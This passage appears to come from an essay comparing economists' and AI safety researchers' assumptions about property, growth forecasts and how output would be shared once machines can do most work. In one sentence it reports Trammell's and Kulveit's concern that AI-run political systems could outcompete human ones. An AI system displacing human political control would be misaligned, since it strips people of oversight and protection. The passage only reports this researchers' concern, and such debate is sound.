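Economists and safety researchers often start from different assumptions about property. Imas told Patel that neither his models nor Trammell's contain any politics. In such models, owners keep their capital unless they sell it, and the remaining question is how they spend the income. Safety researchers are more likely to ask whether courts, voters and armies would still protect that ownership once people were no longer needed. Both can therefore reason correctly even if an economist concludes that people would be rich and a safety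 researcher concludes that they would be helpless.

Trammell expects that once an AI-run political system is much more efficient than the alternatives, it will tend to outcompete them. Kulveit and colleagues fear a similar outcome, although Trammell reached his view while discussing which jobs people would keep.

Economists and safety researchers also use the past differently. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey most often explained their modest growth forecasts by pointing out how slowly electricity, cars and personal computers spread. They also mentioned ageing populations and shortages of energy and chips. These are sensible reasons to doubt a sudden change by 2030, but they are weaker evidence about an economy in which machines have already replaced workers, because no earlier technology did that. Safety researchers rely more on mechanisms, such as competition between firms,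 that could operate in unprecedented conditions. But a real mechanism can still be too slow, or too easy to stop, to matter.

Imas is sceptical of forecasts from his own profession. His example is David Ricardo, the nineteenth-century economist who feared that machines would leave workers unemployed. Machines did take over most of the jobs that Ricardo knew, but he did not foresee the new ones. Imas would rather use prediction markets, which combine many people's views by letting them bet on outcomes. These could improve forecasts of employment next year, but a market on how people and machines will divide output in 2080 would take more than fifty years to pay out.

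Some of the apparent disagreement comes from answering different questions. Karger and colleagues point out that Acemoglu's pessimism about growth and Trammell and Korinek's optimism are partly compatible, because they agree on the economic mechanisms but assume very different levels of AI ability. Surveys could test how much disagreement remains by asking economists and safety researchers to start from the same assumption, for example that machines can do essentially all work by 2060. Both groups would then estimate what share of output people will consume in 2080 and how many people will share in it.
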